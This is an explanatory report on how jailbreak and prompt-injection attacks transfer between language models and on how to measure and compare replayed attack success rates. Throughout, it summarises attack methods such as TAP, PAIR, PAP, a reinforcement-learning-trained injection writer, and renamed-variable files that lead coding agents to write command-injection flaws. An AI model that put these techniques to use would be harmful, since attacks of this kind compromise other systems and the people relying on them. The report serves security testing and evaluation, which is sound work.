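The researchers then calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

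Suppose the shop sends four attack texts to a new model. On the old model, attack text 17 succeeded in seven of its ten generations, attack text 9 in four, attack text 12 in one and attack text 5 in none. On the new model, only 17 and 12 work. Attack text 17 was stronger than both of the texts that failed, while 12 was stronger than 5 but weaker than 9. Strength therefore ranks the successful text above the failed one in three of the four comparisons, and the AUROC is 0.75.

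In the study, an attack's strength on the source model was a good predictor of its success on the target for every pair of highly similar models. It was also a good predictor for some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity doesn't mean an attack will fail. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This result calls for caution. The paper counts 380 pairs but averages the two directions of transfer, which leaves 190 separate comparisons among the same 20 models. The team also chose the four-fifths layer because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship may be weaker for models outside the study.

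For replay, the main limitation is that AUROC measures the order of the prompts, not how many of them work. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and those were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but nearly all the prompts that worked on the source would fail when replayed. The result is more useful for deciding which prompts to send first than for predicting a success rate.

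The study also shows why one generation per prompt is a poor test of transfer. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten responses included scores of both 0 and 1, and for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75. A tester who sends such a prompt once could easily record a failed transfer for an attack that often works.

### Making two models more alike

Similarity and transfer could be correlated for some other reason, so Angell and colleagues also tried to make models more similar. They used distillation, training a source model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They mixed in 5,120 of the source model's own refusals so it would keep refusing harmful requests. The training data included none of the target's answers to harmful prompts.

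The team distilled one model into another for three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen 2.5 14B was distilled from the larger Gemma 2 model, and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distillation between two models of the same family had almost no effect on similarity.

The researchers then selected the prompts that were strong on the source model and averaged their success scores on the target. This average rose in all three pairs at every threshold they used for a strong prompt, from 0.5 to 0.9. New attacks they created on the distilled models also transferred better than those created on the originals. The paper shows the size of these gains only in plots.

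The target didn't change during this experiment, so each of the benchmark's prompts was as likely to work on it after distillation as before. Distillation changed which prompts were strong on the source, so that success on the source became a better predictor of success on the target.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, but it covers only three pairs, each with one training run. Distillation may also have changed the source in other ways, such as how readily it complied with requests, and those changes could have affected which prompts passed the threshold.

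### Results for other kinds of attack

Two models from the same family don't necessarily share a weakness. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for short prompts that make a model write extremely long answers, which can overload the server. They created prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, or trained further, on data from its R1 model. They then sent the same prompts to other models and measured the answers' length.

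On four other Llama models, the answers stayed below 800 tokens. On models fine-tuned on the same R1 data, including several built on Qwen, the answers often passed 4,096 tokens. Answers from four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0 and Kimi v2, were mostly below 800 tokens. For this attack, sharing fine-tuning data mattered more than belonging to the same model family. However, all the prompts came from one source model. Reasoning models such as R1 can also write long answers to ordinary questions, so the attack may not account for all of the extra length.

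In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on models that write code. The attacker adds an ordinary-looking requirement to a programming task, and the model writes code that works but has a security flaw. The team tested whether attacks transferred between DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat and GPT-5.2-chat, using 33 tasks for which all four models had written secure code without the added requirement.

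| Added requirement | Success when attacking each model directly | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|
| More flexibility at the expense of security | 91.7–98.1% | Over 87% from DeepSeek to each of the others |
| An extra function | 81.8–85.7% | Mostly 25–45%, but 61.1% from Gemini to GPT-5.2-chat |
| Simpler, faster or otherwise more practical code | 56.4–61.2% | 5.0–15.8% from DeepSeek to the others |

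The kind of requirement probably explains much of this variation. The demands for flexibility are designed to conflict with security, so any model that follows them will write unsafe code. A request for simpler code can still be met securely, and whether a model drops a safeguard may depend on small details of the request.

However, these rates are based on few tasks. With at most 33 tasks, 61.1% matches 11 of 18 and 15.8% matches 3 of 19, so a single task could change either rate by about five percentage points.

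In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of variables and functions in a program file. When a coding agent later filled in the missing parts of the file, the new names could lead it to write a security flaw. They tested whether the attack transferred across ten models in each of three agents (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex). The results here are for command injection, a flaw that can let an outsider run commands on the computer.

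The files worked more often on the target model than on their source model in 68 of 261 combinations of agent, source and target. Files made with Qwen-3.5-4B in OpenCode succeeded in 20% of attempts on that model and 100% on the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They worked in 10% of attempts on one other Qwen model and never on the remaining seven. In Codex, files made with GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 10% of attempts on that model and 85% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

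Selection explains some of these cases, because the search stopped as soon as a file worked once on the source model, which let some files pass by luck. Three of the 29 sets of files had a 0% success rate on the source model when the team tested them properly, so a single success on any other model would count as an improvement. But luck is a poor explanation for a rise from 20% to 100%, even though each rate comes from only ten attempts.

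Some targets may also tend to write the flaw even without the attack. The team excluded files whose original version led to the flaw, but the paper describes this check separately for each combination of agent and model. Anyone replaying the files on a new target should therefore send the original version too, just as the shop would send "Print the marker word" without the attack.

### How the counting changes the rate

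Chang and colleagues report that 42 of 81 combinations produced the flaw at least once in OpenCode, 66 of 90 in Claude Code and 63 of 90 in Codex. Together, that is 171 of 261, or 66%. But the average success rate across the same 261 combinations in the paper's table is about 12%, compared with 19% when the files were tested on their source models.

Counting incomplete answers can also lower the rate. When files made with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Codex were given to Nemotron-3-Nano, the flaw appeared in 15% of all attempts, but in 60% of those whose code the security tools could analyse.

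The study of code requirements counts a task as a transfer if at least one of the requests that worked on the source model also works on the target. Tasks with more stored requests are therefore more likely to count. If each request independently has a 20% chance of working on the target, a task with three requests has a 49% chance of counting as a transfer ($1 - 0.8^3$), compared with 20% for a task with one.

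| Study | What counts as success on the target | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The best of ten responses scores at least 0.5 | Higher than with one response per prompt |
| Li and colleagues, *ThinkTrap* | No fixed cutoff, as the team compares answer lengths | No single transfer rate |
| Li and colleagues, *Usability as a Weapon* | At least one stored request works for the task | Higher for tasks with more stored requests |
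| Chang and colleagues | At least one attempt works, or the share of attempts that work | 66% or about 12% |

The clearest record for the shop would be the number of hits and generations for each prompt on each model, from which it could calculate either kind of rate. It should also replay the comparison prompts that failed on the old model. If 30% of the old hits and 28% of the old failures work on the new model, the old results barely helped the shop choose which prompts to send.

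### Running the method again

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published descriptions of jailbreak methods into working programs. The team ran 30 methods on ten models, with the same harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The programs were reasonably faithful to the originals, since repeating each paper's own test gave success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average.

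Of the 30 methods, 20 had a success rate of at least 50% on six or more models. But the same method's success rate could vary widely between models. JAIL-CON-CIT ranged from 0% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on Qwen3-14B. Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, where the average across all methods was only 9%.

How well these results predict whether replay will work depends on how each method generates its prompts. Six of the 30 methods revise their prompts based on the target's responses. When one of them succeeds on a new model, it may have used a prompt that no earlier run produced, so its success doesn't show that the old prompts would work.

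Sixteen methods write a prompt in a single pass without querying the target model. EquaCode, for example, relies largely on a template, so its prompts should be much the same for every model. Its success rate ranged from 2% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This comparison is closer to a test of stored prompts, although it includes every prompt, not only those that had already worked.

An attack's format can also matter more on some targets than on others. Methods that write the request as a formal structure, such as code or a specification, averaged a 65% success rate on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. If most prompts in a replay set use one format, the overall transfer rate may mainly reflect how the target handles that format. The shop can check this by reporting the rate for each format separately.

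### Reusing a trained attacker

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompt injections against AI agents. Training rewards the attacker model when an injection works, which makes similar injections more likely. The model can't learn if every early attempt fails, so the team trained it against GPT-5-nano first, then GPT-5.6-Luna, and finally the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra.

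They then tested the attacker on six models it had not trained against. The attacker wrote ten injections for each of the 560 test cases. For comparison, they also used a fixed attack from the benchmark.

| Target | Fixed attack | One injection from the trained attacker | At least one success in ten injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
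| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

The attacker wrote a new injection for each of the ten attempts, so the last column isn't the same as garak's hit@10, and these percentages don't show how often any one stored injection would work.

The paper's results suggest how a stored batch would perform. The attacker writes each injection from a description of the task, without seeing the target's responses, so if the team had sent one stored batch to all six models, the average success rates should have been close to those for new injections. But the paper gives totals for each target and doesn't track individual injections across models. A tester choosing hits for a replay set therefore can't tell whether an injection that worked on GPT-5.6-Terra is more likely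 than the others to work on GPT-6-Luna.

The totals also combine tasks with very different success rates. On GPT-6-Luna, at least one of the ten injections worked in 80% of the GitHub cases, the only kind used in training, and in 15% of the shopping cases.

### Why a stored prompt may fail on a vulnerable model

An attack found by searching on one model may depend on details of that model. The search keeps whatever works, including odd wording that exploits how the model splits text into tokens or where it tends to refuse. Another model may not respond to that wording. A failed transfer can therefore mean that the prompt was fitted too closely to its source model, and the target may be just as easy to attack in another way.

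In their study of code requirements, Li and colleagues attacked the models directly with requests for simpler or more practical code and succeeded in 56% to 61% of cases. When they took the requests that had worked on DeepSeek and sent them to the other three models, the transfer rate was 5% to 16%. The direct attacks covered more tasks and allowed up to three rounds, so the gap doesn't exactly measure how much an attack's fit to its target matters. Still, a tester who saw only the results of the transferred requests would have missed most of the three models' clear vulnerability to this kind of attack.

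A stored prompt can also fail for reasons that have little to do with security, such as using an encoding that the new model can't read. The tester should read some of the responses to failed prompts, because a clear refusal and a confused answer suggest different explanations.

Suppose the shop replays its three prompts on a new model and gets one hit in 30 generations, while the old model still gives nine in 30. The shop should then run a new scan of the new model with the original probes. If other prompts get many hits, the new model is vulnerable and the stored prompts were a poor match for it. If the new scan also finds little, a poor match is a less likely explanation for the low hit rate, though an attack designed against the new model might still succeed.

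### Choosing source models

The shop should scan the target directly if it can, because those hits are the most relevant. Hits from other models are useful for a quick first check, or for estimating which attacks an outsider could prepare without access to the shop's chatbot.

**A single weak source model** is usually a poor choice because selecting the prompts that work on it rules out few of them. In Fang and colleagues' tests, all 30 methods succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but half of them never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. A replay set drawn from GPT-3.5 Turbo's hits would include many prompts that are unlikely to work on the stronger model.

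A high success rate on the source model can also be a poor guide to success on other models. In the *NameTrap* tests with OpenCode, files made with Gemma-4-31B worked in 90% of attempts on that model but averaged 3% on the other nine. Files made with GPT-5.4-mini worked in 5% of attempts on that model but averaged 26% on the others. The pattern was similar in Claude Code, but in Codex the Gemma files worked about as well on other models as on Gemma.

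This is consistent with the finding that stronger prompts transfer better, because Angell and colleagues compared prompts on the same source model, where a higher score means a stronger prompt. The difference between a score of 90% on one model and 5% on another may mostly reflect how resistant the two models are. The shop should therefore rank prompts within each source model instead of applying one cutoff across all of them.

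Yin and colleagues found a related problem when they trained an attacker first on GPT-4o-mini and then on GPT-5.6-Luna. Its injections worked on GPT-5.6-Luna only 0.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% when training started on GPT-5-nano instead. Starting with an easy target can thus leave an attacker ineffective against a harder one, even after further training on the harder model. This is only indirect evidence about stored prompts.

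Scanning several unrelated models should help separate attacks that work widely from those specific to one model. None of these studies tests this for stored prompts, but a simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a scan of model A finds 30 successful attacks. Ten are general attacks with an 80% chance of working on any other model, and the other 20 each have a 5% chance. Replaying all 30 on an unrelated model would produce nine successes on average, a rate of 30%.

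Suppose the shop first sends the 30 prompts to model B and keeps only those that work there. It should be left with about eight general attacks and one of the others. On the same target, six or seven of these nine would succeed, a rate of about 72%. The smaller set has a much higher success rate than the full set but contains fewer attacks that work on the target. For security testing, the shop could keep all 30, record which models each prompt worked on, and send those that worked on the most models first.

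**A relative of the target** is the best substitute when one is available, but the kind of relationship matters. The *ThinkTrap* prompts transferred between models with shared fine-tuning data but did poorly on other members of the Llama family. Versions of the same product may be close enough. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Muse-Spark-1.2, its success rate for a single injection on the newer Muse-Spark-1.3 rose from 6.7% to 45.4%, though this result, too, is for newly written injections.

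Even closely related models can fail on different prompts, as the earlier research on identically trained models found. A related model also won't have the shop's system prompt or filters unless the shop adds them.

Vendors may not disclose their training data, and the shop can't measure a hosted model's internal representations, so it can compare results instead. It would send the same few dozen prompts to the target and to each possible source, with several generations per prompt, and calculate the AUROC for each source. The source with the highest AUROC is the best candidate, but the shop should confirm the choice with new prompts, since it may have scored highest by chance.

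## Can replay results show which model or version is safer?

Replay results can show which of two models failed more often against a particular set of attacks. To conclude that one model is safer, a tester also needs attacks that weren't chosen because they succeeded against only one of the models, a judge that is equally accurate on both, and a difference too large to be due to chance. Most replay sets don't meet the first condition, because they consist of attacks that succeeded against one model.

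### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds against a system, a probability we can't observe directly. To define it, a tester has to state what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacks should cover, and what the attacker knows and can do.

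They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each success rate must be a valid measurement of its probability (measurement validity). Their analogy is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't show which treatment is better.

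Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of attacking a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. GCG searched for a suffix in 500 steps, and the model then answered the final prompt once. Generation Exploitation left the harmful request unchanged and varied the sampling settings. It collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a classifier picked the most harmful one for the judge. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

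The 89% is the chance that at least one of 392 answers succeeds. If a single answer succeeds 1% of the time, that chance is already 98%:

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

Repeated sampling can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best one scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

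The same mistake is easy to make with replay logs if the shop has ten generations per prompt from its old model and only one from the new model. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* suggests a formula for converting a best-of-$K$ rate into an approximate rate per attempt:

$$p \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR})^{1/K}$$

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it can be badly wrong when prompts differ. Suppose 20% of prompts always work and the rest never do. The best-of-50 rate is 20%, which the formula converts to a per-attempt rate of 0.4%, although the true per-attempt rate is also 20%. Sending every prompt to both models the same number of times is more reliable.

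### When the judge is less accurate on one model

Using the same judge for both models doesn't make a comparison fair, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. If $\alpha$ is the true probability of success, $t$ is the judge's true positive rate and $f$ is its false positive rate, the expected success rate is:

$$E(\text{ASR}) = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems whose expected success rates are 46% and 60%. The Promptfoo blog post gives the error rates behind those figures.

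| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, so a check of its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. The tester needs both error rates for each model. With those, we can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

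$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

This gives 0.30/0.60, or 50%, for both systems. But the tester has to label answers from each model by hand to estimate $t$ and $f$, and the estimates are uncertain too. With 50 hand-labelled successes, the 76% could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction.

Differences like these occur in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose suffixes garak reuses, noticed that their judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. In the same work, which of two other models looked safer depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

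Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge can raise or lower the reported score of a garak scan by up to 33%. Garak's published quality figures describe each detector as a whole and aren't broken down by target, so they can't settle a comparison between models.

The attacks may also suit one model's policy better than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that an earlier study had labelled as prohibited political activities under OpenAI's rules. They found that answering would clearly have broken the rules for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Before comparing vendors, the shop should check that every hit in the replay set would break the shop's own rules whichever model produced it.

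Comparing categories within a replay set is just as risky. If the privacy attacks succeed more often than the fraud attacks, the model may be weaker on privacy, or the scanner may have collected better privacy attacks.

### Why the source model looks worse

Suppose the shop scans model A with 1,000 prompts. For simplicity, assume that each prompt either always works on a given model or never does. Model A is vulnerable to 100 of the prompts and model B to 200, including 60 that work on both.

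The shop replays A's 100 hits on both models. All of them succeed on A and 60 succeed on B, so B appears safer, although twice as many of the scanner's prompts work on it. If the shop had scanned B first and replayed its 200 hits, all of them would have succeeded on B and 30% on A, so A would have appeared safer.

Resending the hits to A for a fresh baseline doesn't remove this bias, because the prompts still suit A's weaknesses.

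The most direct solution is to send all 1,000 prompts to both models, which gives the correct rates of 10% and 20%. With only 190 calls to B, the shop could instead test the 100 hits from A and a comparison group of 90 prompts, chosen at random from the 900 that failed on A. It would expect 60 successes among the hits and about 14 in the comparison group. Each of those 14 represents ten prompts, so the estimate for B is 60 + 140 = 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. This estimate would be less precise than a full test, but it would avoid the bias from testing B only on A's hits.

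Both solutions assume that nobody wrote the prompts specifically for A. If an adaptive attack refined them using A's answers, even the failed prompts are tailored to A. The shop would then need to run the same attack on B with the same number of attempts, and replay the prompts that succeeded against each model on the other.

Selection can also strengthen a conclusion. If attacks found by scanning A work more often on B than on A when replayed, that is good evidence that B is weaker against them, because choosing attacks that worked on A biases the comparison toward making A look weaker.

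Comparing two other models, B and C, on A's hits removes A's disadvantage but may put B or C at a disadvantage instead. Suppose B and C are each vulnerable to 100 of the 1,000 prompts, but B was trained on data similar to A's and shares 40 of A's 100 weaknesses, while C shares 15. Their replay rates would be 40% and 15%, although they are equally vulnerable. The comparison is fair only if B and C are equally similar to A. The shop can check this by replaying hits from several unrelated source models and seeing whether B still does worse than C on each set.

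Versions of one product have the same problem. The replayed hits usually come from the old version, so the new one will tend to look safer. This doesn't matter in a regression test, which only checks whether particular attacks still work. To find out whether the new version is safer overall, testers should also scan it with the original probes and replay its hits on the old version. If each version does worse on its own hits, the update may have replaced some weaknesses with others.

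Repeating the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who adds a benchmark to the training data for a new version of a system. The old and new scores then measure different things. garak's built-in prompts are public, so this could happen to any replay set drawn from them.

### A paired test of two models

When both models receive the same prompts, the tester should compare the results prompt by prompt. For example, the shop could send models A and B the same 200 prompts, once each, none of them chosen based on either model's results.

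| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on A** | 50 | 30 |
| **Fails on A** | 12 | 108 |

The success rate is 40% on A (80/200) and 31% on B (62/200). The 50 prompts that worked on both models and the 108 that worked on neither don't help to tell the models apart. If the models were equally vulnerable, we would expect the other 42 to split about evenly. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, measures how far the split is from even:

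$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} \approx 7.7$$

$b$ is the number of prompts that worked only on A, and $c$ is the number that worked only on B. If the models were equally vulnerable, a value of at least 7.7 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points, so A is probably more vulnerable, but the gap could be small.

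A test that treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts is less sensitive. The probability of a gap this large would be about 6% under that test, which many testers would dismiss as inconclusive. Pairing helps because some prompts are strong and others weak on almost any model, and comparing results prompt by prompt removes that variation.

With several generations per prompt, the tester can subtract B's success rate from A's for each prompt and test whether the average difference is zero. Treating ten answers to the same prompt as ten separate pairs would be a mistake, because they provide little information about other prompts.

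A statistical test accounts only for chance. If the 200 prompts had been chosen because they had succeeded against A, that selection alone could have produced the same counts of 30 and 12, and McNemar's statistic would still be 7.7.

Making more comparisons also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally vulnerable, testing every pair at a 5% significance threshold would produce about two false differences on average. The shop should decide in advance which comparison it cares about.

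### Variants of one template are not independent

McNemar's test assumes that each prompt provides separate evidence. Suppose 20 of the 30 prompts that worked only on A are variants of one template. If we count that template once, the split is 11 to 12 and the difference between the models disappears.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for four of garak's prompt sets, each with between 36 and 64 prompts. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute, sent each prompt 25 times to two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B.

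The Hopkins statistic measures clustering. It is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. When calculated from numerical representations of each prompt's meaning, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 for the garak sets.

Their statistical model then groups similar prompts and assumes that every prompt in a group has the same chance of success. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance, because the model gives more weight to the numbers that explain the results well. It then averages the success rates across groups, counting each group equally. The method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a broad range of possibilities and updates them with the data.

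Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping similar prompts changed the comparison between models most for a set of 58 prompts that try to get a model to output terminal control codes. Their success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia before grouping, and 26% and 24% after, so most of the gap had come from large groups of similar prompts.

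The order of the two models isn't certain even after the correction. When Llewellyn and colleagues used hand-labelled groups, the rates were 20% for Mamba and 23% for Pythia, which reverses the ranking. On the other three sets, grouping barely changed the comparison. The two models are also small and old, so the results are better evidence about garak's prompts than about the security of current systems.

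Pythia's corrected interval for the control-code prompts starts and ends at 0.24 after rounding. It covers uncertainty about these particular groups, but doesn't account for other kinds of attack that garak might have included.

For a rough correction, the shop can use a standard formula for grouped samples. If $n$ prompts come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is:

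$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Two hundred prompts in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, are equivalent to about 67 independent prompts. If the differences between A and B are that correlated, McNemar's statistic falls from 7.7 to about 2.6. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 11% of the time, so the shop could no longer be confident that A is weaker.

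### garak's intervals and grades

garak bases its confidence intervals on the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the recorded results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of those rates by default. garak also has a tool, `rebuild_cis`, that adds intervals to older reports or recalculates them with different settings.

The documentation doesn't specify whether garak draws whole prompts or single generations, and the choice can change the interval a lot. For the shop's original scan, drawing single generations gives an interval of about 3% to 9.5%. Drawing whole prompts, with each prompt's ten generations kept together, gives about 0% to 15%, because all 12 hits came from three prompts. The wider interval is the better guide to how the chatbot would respond to other prompts of this kind.

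Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is also a poor way to compare the models. In the 200-prompt example, the separate intervals overlap (about 33% to 47% for A and 25% to 37% for B), but the paired test still shows a difference.

garak offers another kind of comparison, which garak's *Calibration* explains. The project tests a "bag" of recent models of different sizes, with at most two from any provider and a preference for open-weight models. For each combination of probe and detector, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of their pass rates (the share of attacks that failed). A new target receives a Z-score:

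$$Z = \frac{\text{target's pass rate} - \text{mean pass rate}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A score of +1 means the target's pass rate is one standard deviation above the mean, and garak labels anything higher as much better than average. The score helps with probes that almost every model fails or passes, but it doesn't replace the success rate. If the bag's mean pass rate is 15% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a target with a pass rate of 30% scores +1.5 even though 70% of the attacks work on it.

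A Z-score can also change when garak's developers update the bag of models, so the shop should compare versions using the same calibration. The published calibration doesn't apply to the shop's own replay probe, because nobody has run that probe on those models. Comparing the shop's selected hits with garak's results for a whole probe would make the target look far worse than it is.

### Setting an alarm threshold

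A team that replays attacks every day needs a rule for when a change deserves attention. Promptfoo's drift guide includes a sample script that stops a deployment and reports a "security regression" if the attack success rate is above 15%. Promptfoo gives this figure as an example and recommends setting the threshold based on the application and the team's risk tolerance.

Suppose the true rate is 12% and the script runs 100 independent tests. The alarm goes off if at least 16 attacks succeed. The probability of that is:

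$$P(X \ge 16) = \sum_{k=16}^{100} \binom{100}{k} 0.12^k \, 0.88^{100-k} \approx 0.14$$

That is about one run in seven, so a daily test would produce roughly one false alarm a week. If an update raised the true rate to 18%, the test would miss the increase about a quarter of the time.

Similar prompts make false alarms more common. If the 100 tests were 20 templates with five variants each, and each template's variants always succeeded or failed together, the false alarm rate would rise to about 21%.

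Replaying the same prompts every day makes chance alarms less likely. If 12 of the 100 attacks always work and the other 88 never do, the result is 12% every day and the alarm never goes off by chance. The 14% applies when each run uses new tests, as with Promptfoo's sample script, which regenerates them each time.

The shop could lower its false alarm rate to about 3% by using 400 tests. It could also repeat the test after an alarm and act only if both runs exceed the threshold. That would lower the false alarm rate to about 2%, but the shop would detect a true rise to 18% only about half the time.

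A fixed 15% threshold makes little sense for a replay set made of hits, because the attacks may succeed 30% of the time even if the target hasn't changed. The shop should set the threshold from repeated runs on the unchanged chatbot. It should also look at individual prompts, because the return of one serious attack may matter more than a small rise in the average success rate.

### Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8

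*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how these problems affect a large comparison. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), which develops HackAgent, the scanner that ran the attacks. The study is independent of Anthropic.

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of attack:

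- **TAP** uses an attacker model to write and refine a branching set of prompts, guided by scores for the target's answers.
- **PAIR** rewrites a prompt in response to the target's refusals.
- **PAP** rewrites the request once in a persuasive form, without seeing the target's answer.
- **h4rm3l** applies fixed changes, such as encoding the text or splitting it into parts.

A scoring model first flagged possible successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed them, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four labeled the answer harmful. The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max.

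| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Only the TAP and PAP results cover the same requests for all three models. In those results, the newest model did worst and Fable 5 did best. Fable 5's result is fairly robust, since it had the lowest rate in nine of the ten categories, and its rate was also lowest whether Franco required one judge's vote or all five.

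The ranking of the other two, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, depends on the voting rule. If one vote is enough, the combined rate is 10.39% for Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five votes are required, it is 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. The judges differed widely in strictness. Gemini confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%.

Which model is safer also depends on the kind of request. For cybersecurity requests, attacks had a success rate of 9.24% against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was weaker on economic crime and psychological manipulation, and its attack success rate for psychological manipulation was 45.6%. A company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably rank the two models differently from one choosing a general chatbot.

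Judges' errors can distort the gaps between models even when every model is scored by the same judges, as the example of the two equally vulnerable systems shows. Franco argues that using the same judges leaves those gaps intact, but the judges could be less accurate on some models than on others. In a small manual check of Fable 5.1's answers to PAP, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful material. If such answers are harder to classify, the judges could be less accurate on a model that writes them more often. Nobody has checked the judges' accuracy on each model at scale.

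#### Answers that never came

The models also differed in how often they answered at all.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that received an answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success among answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP success among answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes mostly from declining to answer, while the differences under PAP reflect how well the models resist persuasion. The conclusion about TAP is less certain than it appears because each model answered a different selection of prompts. If Fable 5 declined to answer the prompts most likely to succeed, or the least likely ones, its 9.74% isn't comparable with the 10.13% for Opus 4.8.

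For an operator, an empty answer to a harmful request is a successful defence, so the rate across all attempts is the better measure of risk. But every request in the study was harmful, so the results can't show whether Fable 5 would also leave ordinary customers without an answer.

#### A different attacker for the newest model

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. Both attacker models had been modified so that they wouldn't refuse to write attacks. A better attacker could have raised the success rates against Fable 5.1 even if it was no more vulnerable than Fable 5.

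Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap. A stronger attacker should help about equally with every kind of attack, but the gap was much larger under PAP than under TAP. Fable 5.1 also did better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests under TAP, with rates of 5.5% and 10.2%. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

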